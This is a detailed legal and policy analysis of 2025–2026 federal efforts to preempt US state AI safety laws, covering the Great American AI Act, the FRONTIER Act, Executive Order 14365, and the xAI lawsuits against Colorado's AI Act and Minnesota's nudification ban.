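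Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws that called for, among other things, a legislative proposal. The White House published its framework on March 20, 2026. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* quotes its central test, that Congress should make sure "state laws do not govern areas better suited to the federal government" or work against the national strategy for AI dominance. The framework would let states keep their zoning powers over AI infrastructure and control of their own use of AI.

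The framework is a request to Congress, so it preempts no state law. Its test would also make a poor statute because it does not identify which areas are "better suited" to federal control, which is most of what the two sides disagree about.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Trahan cited Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had announced in April, as a reason for supporting the bill. Eight days after the draft appeared, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, and in practice the company had to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, treats that episode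 as proof that federal officials were already regulating frontier models with powers designed for other purposes.

The draft would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Any frontier developer with revenue above $50 million would have had to report critical safety incidents within 15 days to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Independent organizations licensed by the center would have audited the large developers. Much of this came from the states, and Bullock notes that some provisions repeat SB 53 almost word for word.

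In exchange, states would lose some of their authority for three years. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes the affected laws as "specifically targeting the development of AI models". The draft's operative clause differs slightly, providing that no state may "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development means what a developer does to a model before deployment, including training it, fine-tuning it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The draft preserves generally applicable laws, common law remedies, and state laws on activities at or after deployment.

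Everyone agrees that this clause was meant to cover the three frontier laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a question-and-answer document from Trahan's office that called them "federalized" and also listed California's law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. People disagreed about how far the clause reached beyond the three laws.

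Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does as well as what it says. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a federal statute on slaughterhouses preempted California's ban on selling meat from pigs too weak to walk, because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. By the same reasoning, a chatbot law that companies could obey only by retraining their models would be a law about AI development. Bullock therefore thinks the draft would have preempted parts of Texas and Colorado law and might have preempted child safety laws for chatbots.

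A published reply, *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, objects that Bullock keeps writing "AI development" where the draft has "AI model development". Only a few companies train frontier models, while many build products on them, and most state laws concern the products. Idaho's chatbot law, one of Bullock's examples, requires disclosures, suicide protocols and protections for minors. An operator can provide all of this through filters, account settings and human review without changing the model.

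The reply is mostly right about existing laws, since the draft defines a model as a set of numerical weights and expressly protects state rules for products that incorporate one. But the reply does not answer Bullock's larger worry, about laws that states have yet to pass. If frontier models become more dangerous, a state may want to regulate how companies train and test them, and the clause would cover such a law on either reading. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that the core safety work happens at the developer, so a state that can regulate only deployment has no authority over the company best able to fix a dangerous or biased model.

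The three-year limit made the bargain less one-sided. State laws that legislators had not repealed would become enforceable again when the preemption expired, unless Congress extended the preemption as it did the internet tax ban.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan reworked the frontier provisions over seven weeks and introduced them on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The new bill replaced the contested distinction between development and deployment with a list of subjects. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States keep their generally applicable laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for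 minors, and control of their own procurement.

The word "new" could cause years of litigation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) says that the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois statutes. But SB 53's obligations have applied since January 2026, so California could argue that they are not new. A developer would answer that "new" means additional to the federal duties, and that the ban on enforcing laws, not just adopting them, would have little effect if it exempted every law already in force. California's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word, though the developer's better fits the sponsors' purpose. Congress should delete "new" if it wants to preempt SB 53.

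The list also omits direct safety mandates. It covers disclosure, auditing and reporting, along with any requirement to register or obtain approval before developing a model. A requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, would fall outside the list, so developers would have to argue that it obstructed the federal scheme. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers is outside the list too. That helps employees because the federal bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

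Other parts of the bill match or go beyond the state laws. Developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours, as in New York and Illinois, and would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would need a licensed organization to continuously assess whether their precautions are adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. No state official has that power under the three frontier laws.

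States would keep some enforcement power. A state attorney general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue for up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait, and a binding judgment in the federal case could end it.

If Congress passed the bill unchanged, it would be a poor exchange for the states for two reasons. First, Section 9's preemption would take effect on enactment, while the federal framework and audit duties would begin at least a year later. California could therefore lose its framework requirement for a year before the federal one arrived. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that the preemption, unlike the June draft's, never expires. Second, the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower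 them. If developers learned to build dangerous models more cheaply, only Congress could extend the federal disclosure and audit rules to those models, and states would be barred from filling the gap.

The narrower clause won over some earlier opponents, including Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group. It had opposed the June draft but endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to Capitol Releases.

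### From a ceiling toward a floor

In September the Senate began work on its own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on talks between Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell how many state laws it would override, or whether the federal duty of care would replace state negligence law or apply alongside it.

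Two proposals of November 19, a revision by Trahan and an outline for a bill called the SAFE AI Act, would instead keep stronger state rules. The federal standard would then be a minimum rather than a maximum.

Whether a federal minimum protects stricter state laws depends on its savings clause. If the clause only limits the statute's express preemption, a company can still argue that a stricter state rule obstructs federal policy, which is how Honda won in *Geier*. To prevent that, Congress would have to write that a state requirement does not conflict with the federal one merely because it is stricter. Defining "stronger" would also help, because a court could struggle to decide which state duties exceed a federal scheme that is stricter in some respects and looser in others. Illinois, for example, requires an audit every year, while the FRONTIER Act would require an assessment at least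 every six months of whether the largest developers' precautions are adequate.

### SB 53 under each proposal

Suppose thieves steal the weights of a large developer's released model and use the model in an attack that injures people in California. SB 53 requires the company to have published a framework describing, among other things, how it protects its weights. The company must also report the theft to the state within 15 days. One of the injured people sues the company in state court, claiming that it was negligent in guarding the weights.

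| Proposal | Published framework | Incident report to California | Negligence suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | Unenforceable for ten years | Unenforceable for ten years | Probably survives |
| Senate moratorium, 2025 | Unenforceable if California takes the broadband money | Unenforceable if California takes the broadband money | Probably survives |
| Great American AI Act | Preempted for three years and replaced by a federal duty | Probably preempted for three years and replaced by a federal duty | Survives |
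| FRONTIER Act | Probably preempted, with a federal duty a year later | Probably preempted; the state attorney general can receive the federal report | Survives unless it conflicts with federal rules |
| Proposals of November 19 | Survives where stronger than the federal rule | Survives where stronger than the federal rule | Probably survives |

The Great American AI Act would less clearly preempt the duty to report the incident than the duty to have a framework. The draft preserves state laws on activities after deployment, and the model had already been released when it was stolen. California could therefore argue that the draft preserves its duty to report the theft. The sponsors' summary shows that they plainly meant to replace the whole statute, but it is weaker evidence of the Act's meaning than the text.

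The negligence suit survives more often because negligence law applies to everyone. The moratorium's phrase "law or regulation" also helps the suit, because the Supreme Court read similar words in *Sprietsma*, the propeller guard case, as covering statutes and regulations but not common law claims. The June draft removes most of the doubt by expressly preserving common law remedies.

The FRONTIER Act is less clear. It preempts any "other requirement" within its three subjects, and the Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that a state's "requirements" normally include duties enforced through lawsuits. The suit in the example should still go ahead, because carelessness with model weights is not a failure to disclose, audit or report, and the bill saves generally applicable requirements that do not target AI developers. The company would have a better defense under *Geier*. If a federally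 licensed organization had approved its security, a jury that found the same security inadequate would arguably be undoing a federal judgment. The injured person would also lose useful evidence if SB 53's framework duty were no longer enforceable, because a broken public promise makes carelessness easier to prove.

### One national rule or many

The most familiar argument for a single federal rule is cost. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, backed the FRONTIER Act as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Another argument is competition with China. Kevin Frazier told a House Judiciary subcommittee that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall American development while adversaries put their laws and resources behind AI. Both arguments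 are stronger against the hundreds of state AI bills than against the three frontier laws, and it is hard to see how publishing a safety framework would help China take the lead.

A stronger objection is that one state could end up governing the rest. Adam Thierer, in testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, argued that the Constitution gives Congress the lead role in protecting interstate commerce and that Congress should stop states from imposing AI mandates beyond their borders. A developer cannot easily train one model for Illinois and another for Ohio, so the strictest state could set the practical standard even with a federal minimum in place.

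Bullock does not support broad preemption, but Bullock's argument that states lack the capacity to regulate AI safety well may be the best reason for a federal statute. Elon Musk's company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that Bullock calls "barebones", and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. Illinois lets companies pay their own auditors and gives no agency express power to write rules for them, so auditors may compete for business by being lenient. The Commerce Department has long experience writing detailed rules and could set minimum standards for both frameworks and audits. This argument supports federal duties, which Congress could impose without forbidding states to add more.

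Defenders of state authority mostly argue that states act faster than Congress. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor of state law into a federal ceiling, and that states had served as a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled. More than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and an independent) asked Congress on June 16 to drop the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said any such federal law "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

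Congress's record supports setting a federal minimum rather than a ceiling, which would bar states from adopting stricter rules. Three states passed frontier safety laws within about a year, while Congress passed none, so a ceiling adopted now could remain unchanged long after the technology has made it outdated. If Congress insists on a ceiling anyway, states would lose much less if the law set an expiry date for it, started it no earlier than the federal duties, and allowed a regulator to widen coverage as well as narrow it. The FRONTIER Act does none of these things.

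### The new Congress and the president's veto

As of early December 2026, no federal statute preempts the three frontier laws. The FRONTIER Act will die when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first, and passage looks very unlikely. Its sponsors can reintroduce it, but they will face a different House and Senate. Axios predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, their own framework would probably replace Trahan's bipartisan deal. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) writes that November's election results won't end the state patchwork but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

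Any such standard needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Trump has repeatedly asked Congress to displace state AI laws and has no obvious reason to sign a bill that leaves the stricter ones in force. Republicans who want to block stricter state laws would need Democratic votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Jung, who writes for the free-market group TechFreedom, concludes that preemption will require a bipartisan compromise.

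The most likely terms are a federal statute at least as demanding as SB 53 that preempts state laws only on the subjects it covers. Until Congress agrees on something like this, its inaction protects the states. New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress begins.

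## The December 2025 executive order against state AI laws

Even without a statute that displaces a state law, a president can have federal lawyers sue the state, direct agencies to use powers Congress has already given them, and have officials attach conditions to some grants. President Trump ordered all three on December 11, 2025, in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), usually known as Executive Order 14365. He also asked for new legislation. Nearly a year later, SB 53 was still in force, and federal officials had publicly finished only two of the order's seven tasks.

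Trump complained that fifty sets of state rules would burden companies, especially start-ups, and that some states were regulating beyond their borders or forcing "ideological bias" into AI models. He singled out only one state law, Colorado's AI Act, and wrote that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might make models "produce false results".

The order does not bind states. *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), an analysis the law firm ZwillGen published a week after Trump signed the order, concluded that state AI laws remained enforceable unless a court or Congress acted. The order can affect those laws only through what each agency can do under existing law.

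| Task | Who | Deadline | Statute cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a task force to sue states | Attorney general | January 10, 2026 | None |
| List "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce Department | March 11, 2026 | A statute on telecommunications and information policy |
| Deny leftover broadband money to states with listed laws | Commerce Department | March 11, 2026 | The broadband program's statute |
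| Consider similar conditions on other grants | All agencies | None | None |
| Open an inquiry into a federal reporting standard for AI models | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after the list appears | None |
| Explain when federal law overrides state laws on AI output | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | March 11, 2026 | The federal ban on deceptive business practices |
| Draft legislation for Congress | Two White House advisers | None | None |

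The attorney general can sue on behalf of the United States without a special statute, and any president may recommend legislation. But the FCC and the agencies that award grants need a statute that authorizes them to act, and Trump left it to them to identify one.

### The task force and the missing list

The Justice Department set up its AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) noted that no other agency met its deadline. The department could already sue states, so the task force gave it no new power, only lawyers assigned to these lawsuits and a mandate to prioritize them. Trump suggested the department argue that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt them, and he also allowed any other ground the attorney general considered valid.

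The two grounds the order names, interstate commerce and preemption by existing federal regulations, are weak against the frontier laws. *Ross*, the pork case, made the commerce argument much harder to win, and no federal regulation covers the safety of frontier models. The First Amendment is a better argument against the duty to publish risk assessments, but the speech rights belong to the developers, so the government would have to show that it may sue on their behalf. In 1980 a federal appeals court refused to let the federal government sue Philadelphia over police violations of residents' constitutional rights, because no statute authorized the suit. A developer that sued for itself would not have this problem.

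The department and xAI both challenged Colorado's AI Act in court, but the state replaced the act in May 2026 before any judge ruled.

The Commerce Department's list would only record the department's opinion and has no legal force of its own, but other parts of the order depend on it. The task force would take referrals from it, states with listed laws would lose broadband money, and the FCC's deadline runs from the list's publication. Trump told the department to look for laws that make AI models alter their "truthful outputs" and laws that may unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose or report information. A hostile reader could easily place SB 53 in the second group.

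Representatives Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, both Republicans, wrote to the department on February 19 asking it to include the Colorado act and New York's RAISE Act on the list, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026). In the letter, which the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans published, they argued that generally applicable laws already protect consumers from many AI risks. The White House seems to share their view of New York's law. Hayden (2026) writes in *Patchwork or Consensus?* that the administration has cited the RAISE Act as an example of a "woke" state law.

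The department missed its deadline and had still not published its list in June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), an account from late November, does not include the list among the year's main federal moves. So the department has apparently named neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act. The delay may not help the states much, because legislators cannot tell whether a bill would put their state on the list, and a state would struggle to challenge the list before it exists.

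### A federal reporting standard

The FCC inquiry is the part of the order most directly aimed at laws like SB 53. The FCC would consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws, and the three frontier laws mostly require reporting and disclosure.

One objection to FCC preemption of state AI laws is that Congress gave the agency authority over communication by wire and radio, and training an AI model is neither. *Louisiana Public Service Commission* bars an agency from enlarging its own jurisdiction, even if a national rule would be useful. The FCC has lost this kind of case even over broadband, a more familiar field for the agency. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation*, an appeals court in 2016 threw out the FCC's attempt to preempt North Carolina and Tennessee laws restricting city-owned broadband networks.

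The FCC is willing to override states on telephone lines, its traditional business, where it has a better claim to authority than it does over AI models. In July 2026 it let AT&T shut down 360 telephone wire centers that served nearly 200,000 Californian customers, and in November California sued over the FCC's plan to preempt the state's rules on retiring copper lines, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Audit-Ready on BEAD, California Sues FCC* (2026).

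The FCC's deadline has not started to run because Commerce has not published its list. There is no sign that the FCC has opened an inquiry early. An FCC standard might benefit developers even if it could not preempt state law, because California and New York could accept it in place of their own incident reporting rules.

### The FTC and "truthful outputs"

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Trump told the agency to explain when this ban preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. On July 1, 2026, almost four months late, its commissioners voted 2–0 to seek public comment on a draft, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

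The draft uses the ordinary test for deception, which Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) gives as a material statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Under the draft's reasoning, users expect an AI system to pursue the goals they give it, so a company misleads them if it secretly steers the answers toward some other goal. A state law that makes the company do this conflicts with Section 5. The FTC (2026) gave Colorado's AI Act as its example when it announced the draft, and described such a law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

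Under the proposal, a company could not excuse steering by pointing to the state law. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that steering deceives consumers even when its purpose is to comply with anti-discrimination law. Colorado had replaced its act seven weeks before the vote, and the new version uses existing civil rights laws as the standard for bias, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026).

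The FTC relies on implied preemption, so it has to show that the state law conflicts with Section 5. But BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) observes that the draft emphasizes telling consumers about steering rather than prohibiting it outright. A company could therefore obey Colorado's law, tell its users that it does so, and satisfy both state and federal requirements. The FTC would then have to argue obstacle preemption, meaning that Colorado was frustrating a purpose of Congress. But Congress banned deceptive practices in 1938, and states have enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside that ban for decades.

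The form of the document is also a problem. BCLP calls a policy statement the least binding kind of agency guidance, and a court would owe this one little deference on a question of preemption. A regulation that the FTC properly adopts can override a conflicting state law, but a policy statement is not a regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, overstated this limit when it told the FTC that it "does not have the authority to preempt state law".

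Other objections concern free speech. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that the draft would have the FTC decide which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that its vagueness would let officials pressure developers informally. Miller and Whitford (2026) reported the day after the vote, in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns*, that even some supporters of preemption had doubts about the draft.

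The FTC had not adopted a final version by late November. Even if it does and a court accepts the whole theory, the frontier laws should be safe from it, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act make companies publish documents and report incidents, and neither requires them to change a model's answers.

### Conditions on broadband money

Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold leftover broadband money from states with onerous AI laws "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The money, known as non-deployment funds, comes from BEAD, a $42.45 billion grant program. Officials expected about $21 billion to remain after approving every state's construction plan, partly because the Trump administration had pushed down building costs. The condition resembles the Senate's plan of June 2025, which would have tied BEAD grants to a moratorium, but it has no new act of Congress behind it.

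The spending power belongs to Congress, so an agency can add a funding condition only if a statute allows it. The broadband statute lets states use leftover money for purposes such as mapping, connecting community institutions and helping people get online. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) notes that the statute also covers "any use determined necessary" to further the program's goals. This language lets the agency approve uses of the money, but it does not obviously let the agency exclude a state because of an unrelated law.

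Even Congress faces limits. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that withheld 5 percent of certain federal highway funds from states where people under 21 could buy alcohol. The Court explained what makes a condition on a grant valid:

- The spending must serve the general welfare.
- Congress must state the condition clearly enough for states to know what they are accepting.
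- The condition should relate to the federal interest in the program.
- It must not require states to violate the Constitution.
- The financial pressure must not amount to compulsion.

The Court first found compulsion in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Medicaid case. Chief Justice John Roberts also wrote that Congress may not surprise states with "post-acceptance" conditions, meaning new terms for a program they have already joined.

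That principle protects the construction money best. Almost every state had a signed award agreement by September, according to Roll Call. The order also does not apply to those funds.

The condition on the leftover money is a closer question. States joined the program under a 2021 statute and a 2022 notice. According to the Congressional Record (2025), the notice's requirements included coordinating with local and Tribal governments and giving weight to a builder's compliance with labor law. Neither the statute nor the notice mentions state AI laws. A state would argue that the leftover money is part of the grant it accepted on those terms. The government would reply that no state has a right to spend the money until the department approves a use, so the condition applies to something the state has not yet received. The state has the better argument because nothing in the statute would have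 warned it of this condition.

The condition also has little to do with broadband. Trump evidently expected this objection, because he told the department to explain how fragmented AI regulation threatens BEAD-funded networks and the AI applications that depend on them. The drinking-age condition in *Dole* was clearly related to highway funding, since young people were driving across state lines to drink. It is much harder to see how a safety framework on OpenAI's website affects rural broadband.

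States would have a weaker case if they argued that they were being coerced. California's share of the program was about $1.86 billion, and in November it accepted $1.4 billion for construction. That leaves less than $500 million, well under 1 percent of the state's annual spending.

No state is known to have lost broadband money over an AI law. The department never issued the notice due in March. In September it announced a new round of construction grants but left it to later guidance to specify which states would be ineligible (Broadband Breakfast, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). Officials said the next day that this guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). States without any AI law are waiting for the same $21 billion, so the delay is not a punishment for regulating AI.

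The program's other conditions have caused more trouble. California accepted its construction money over the objections of consumer advocates, who feared the terms would effectively nullify the state's net neutrality law. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the state responded that it still wanted to enforce that law. A similar dispute could follow if the AI condition ever appears in a grant agreement.

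Trump also told every agency to consider conditions on its discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending AI law would not have to repeal it, but would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted. These conditions could be easier to defend in court than the broadband one, because a state would see the terms before it accepted the money. Each agency would still need authority from Congress to impose a condition, and the condition would need a plausible connection to the grant's purpose.

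### What the legislative request had to spare

The order's request for legislation led to the White House framework of March 20, 2026. Trump had instructed its drafters not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on three subjects: child safety, AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from generally applicable permitting reforms), and the states' own purchase and use of AI. Frontier safety was not among them, though the drafters could exempt other subjects.

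The order's child safety exemption covers only the legislative request. Nothing in the text stops the task force from suing over a child safety law, or Commerce from listing one. ZwillGen, however, describes child safety as exempt from the federal preemption efforts in general.

Some of the president's allies would exempt more state laws from preemption. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, wants a federal framework to distinguish protections "such as child safety and transparency" from what it calls Colorado-style ideological mandates. SB 53 is mostly a transparency law, so it would benefit if the White House adopted this distinction.

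### Pressure on Republican legislators

The order's clearest effects so far have been political. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the White House was calling legislators in Republican states to seek changes to AI bills it disliked, an approach it described as "whack-a-mole".

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, had a bill much like SB 53. It would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, and protected employees who disclosed problems. The White House called the bill "unfixable", according to an earlier Broadband Breakfast headline. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew the bill in 2026 and plans to bring it back in the coming session. The White House's opposition probably led to the withdrawal, but a bill can fail in a state legislature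 for many reasons.

The changes in Colorado are harder to attribute to the order. According to EPIC, the new version of the AI Act removed "many important safety and testing requirements", and legislators passed it while the state faced lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. But they had already postponed the original act in August 2025, four months before Trump signed the order. New York also rewrote the RAISE Act after the order, in March 2026. Federal pressure is a poor explanation for that rewrite because it brought the act closer to SB 53, the sort of disclosure law that Trump had told Commerce to examine.

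Other Republicans resisted openly. Days before the order, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida wrote that an executive order cannot preempt state legislation, and promoted an AI bill of his own. Legislators across the country introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to a Future of Privacy Forum count cited in The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026). That count is weak evidence about frontier safety, since the bills cover every kind of AI and most fail. Illinois is better evidence, because after the order its legislators passed the strictest of the three frontier laws. In late November, Governor Newsom asked California's legislature to expand the state's AI safety protections within 30 days, before he leaves office.

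Fiefia still opposes broad preemption, and says Utah legislators are considering mandatory audits. But he most wants states to keep their powers over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. He wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the main subject of SB 53.

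## Colorado and Minnesota: state AI laws challenged in court

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AI laws in Colorado and Minnesota, and the Justice Department filed papers in both cases. Colorado's legislators repealed their law in May 2026 before any judge had ruled on it. Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images took effect on August 1, and a federal appeals court suspended it two months later in a one-sentence order. No court has decided whether either law was constitutional. A company could bring many of the same arguments against SB 53, though some apply poorly to it.

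### Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, SB 24-205, applied to "high-risk" systems, which make or heavily influence important decisions about people in areas such as employment, housing, lending and education. Developers of these systems had to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. Algorithmic discrimination included unintended effects as well as deliberate bias, so a lender's scoring model could count as discriminatory if it unlawfully disadvantaged one racial group.

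Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Jenner & Block, summarize the more specific duties. A developer had to disclose how it trained a system and what discrimination risks might arise. A deployer, the business using the system, had to adopt a risk management policy, carry out impact assessments, and tell consumers when AI was involved in an important decision about them.

xAI sued on April 9, 2026, less than twelve weeks before the act was due to take effect. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists four grounds: free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection. The speech claim had two main parts. xAI argued that developing an AI model is an "expressive act", so a state that makes a company change its training data is interfering with the company's speech. It also attacked the disclosure duties separately, as compelled statements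 about how it reduces bias, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*.

The Justice Department moved to join the suit on April 24, its first intervention in a case about a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It relied only on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The department objected that the act made companies prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex while exempting some discrimination meant to advance "diversity". On this view, Colorado was pushing companies to treat people differently by race to even out the results.

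The judge let the department join the case the same day. Rocky Mountain Voice explains that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 left the judge no discretion. The act lets the attorney general join an equal protection case about race, religion, sex or national origin by certifying that the case is "of general public importance".

### Why Colorado repealed its act

Colorado officials had turned against the act well before anyone sued. In its complaint, xAI (2026) quoted the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, who said in August 2025 that the law was "really problematic" and needed fixing. The governor called a special session that month partly to fix it, but legislators only postponed the law's effective date from February to June 30, 2026. Trump's executive order and xAI's suit both came later, so neither can have caused the delay.

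The repeal is harder to explain, but the state's own doubts were probably the main cause, and the lawsuits probably made it harder to settle for another delay. When xAI sued, legislators had not introduced any bill that session to amend the act, and they had to adjourn by May 13. Jenner & Block then predicted that the Justice Department's involvement might prompt another attempt to amend or delay the act. Legislators replaced it within five weeks of the suit. But their attorney general also disliked the act, and this session was their last regular chance to change it before June 30.

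Those doubts are hard to separate from industry lobbying. Weiser had worried in 2025 that the act would stifle innovation and drive companies out of Colorado, and the industry usually raises the same objections. The dates cannot show whether lobbyists persuaded officials or officials reached that view on their own.

The replacement relies on existing civil rights laws and has fewer safety and testing requirements, so xAI and the federal government got much of what they wanted without proving any of their claims. Officials in California and New York have not shown a similar wish to abandon their frontier laws.

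### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota's HF 1606 forbids the owners and operators of websites, apps and other software from letting people "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person. An image counts if it shows an intimate part, such as the breast or inner thigh, that the original did not, and is realistic enough that a reasonable person would think the part belonged to the person pictured. A company can face a penalty of up to $500,000, and victims can sue. The law exempts images that depend substantially on a human creator's skill, such as a picture edited by hand in Photoshop.

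The bill passed the House 132–1 and the Senate 65–0, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt*, 2026). Women testified for it after a family friend made fake pornography of them and dozens of others. xAI's image tool was also an obvious target. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that xAI's Grok produced 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children.

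xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. It accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nude images, and says it already forbids users to make them. Its objection is that the ban restricts too much lawful speech. The law has no exception for political or artistic work, so it could cover a satirical picture of a politician as a shirtless strongman. It also covers images made with the subject's consent. And a company can be liable even if it did not know about an image and had tried to block it, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, explains.

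In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office first argued that xAI had no speech of its own at stake, because Grok is a tool and its users make the images. It also argued that xAI could not speak for those users, because the company bans the ones who nudify people and has sued some of them. The state then argued that the law deserves only intermediate scrutiny because it regulates a product feature, regardless of an image's message. Under that test, a law must serve a substantial government interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

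Minnesota's claim that the law ignores content is hard to accept, because nobody can tell whether a company has broken it without looking at what an image depicts. The state has a stronger argument that xAI challenged the whole statute before anyone had enforced it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that such a challenge succeeds only if a law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Sexual images of real children have no First Amendment protection, and Minnesota noted that xAI offered no figures on how many lawful images the ban would stop.

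xAI's best point is probably the lack of any requirement that a company know what its users are doing. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made booksellers liable for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them, because cautious sellers would stop stocking lawful books too. Minnesota could reply that a bookseller cannot read every book, whereas xAI admits that it can switch off the relevant feature. The company did change Grok in Minnesota before the first ruling on its request for a preliminary injunction, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*.

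Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on July 31 and again on September 4, without ruling on any of these issues. His main reason was that xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a case tracker, notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment. He also refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*).

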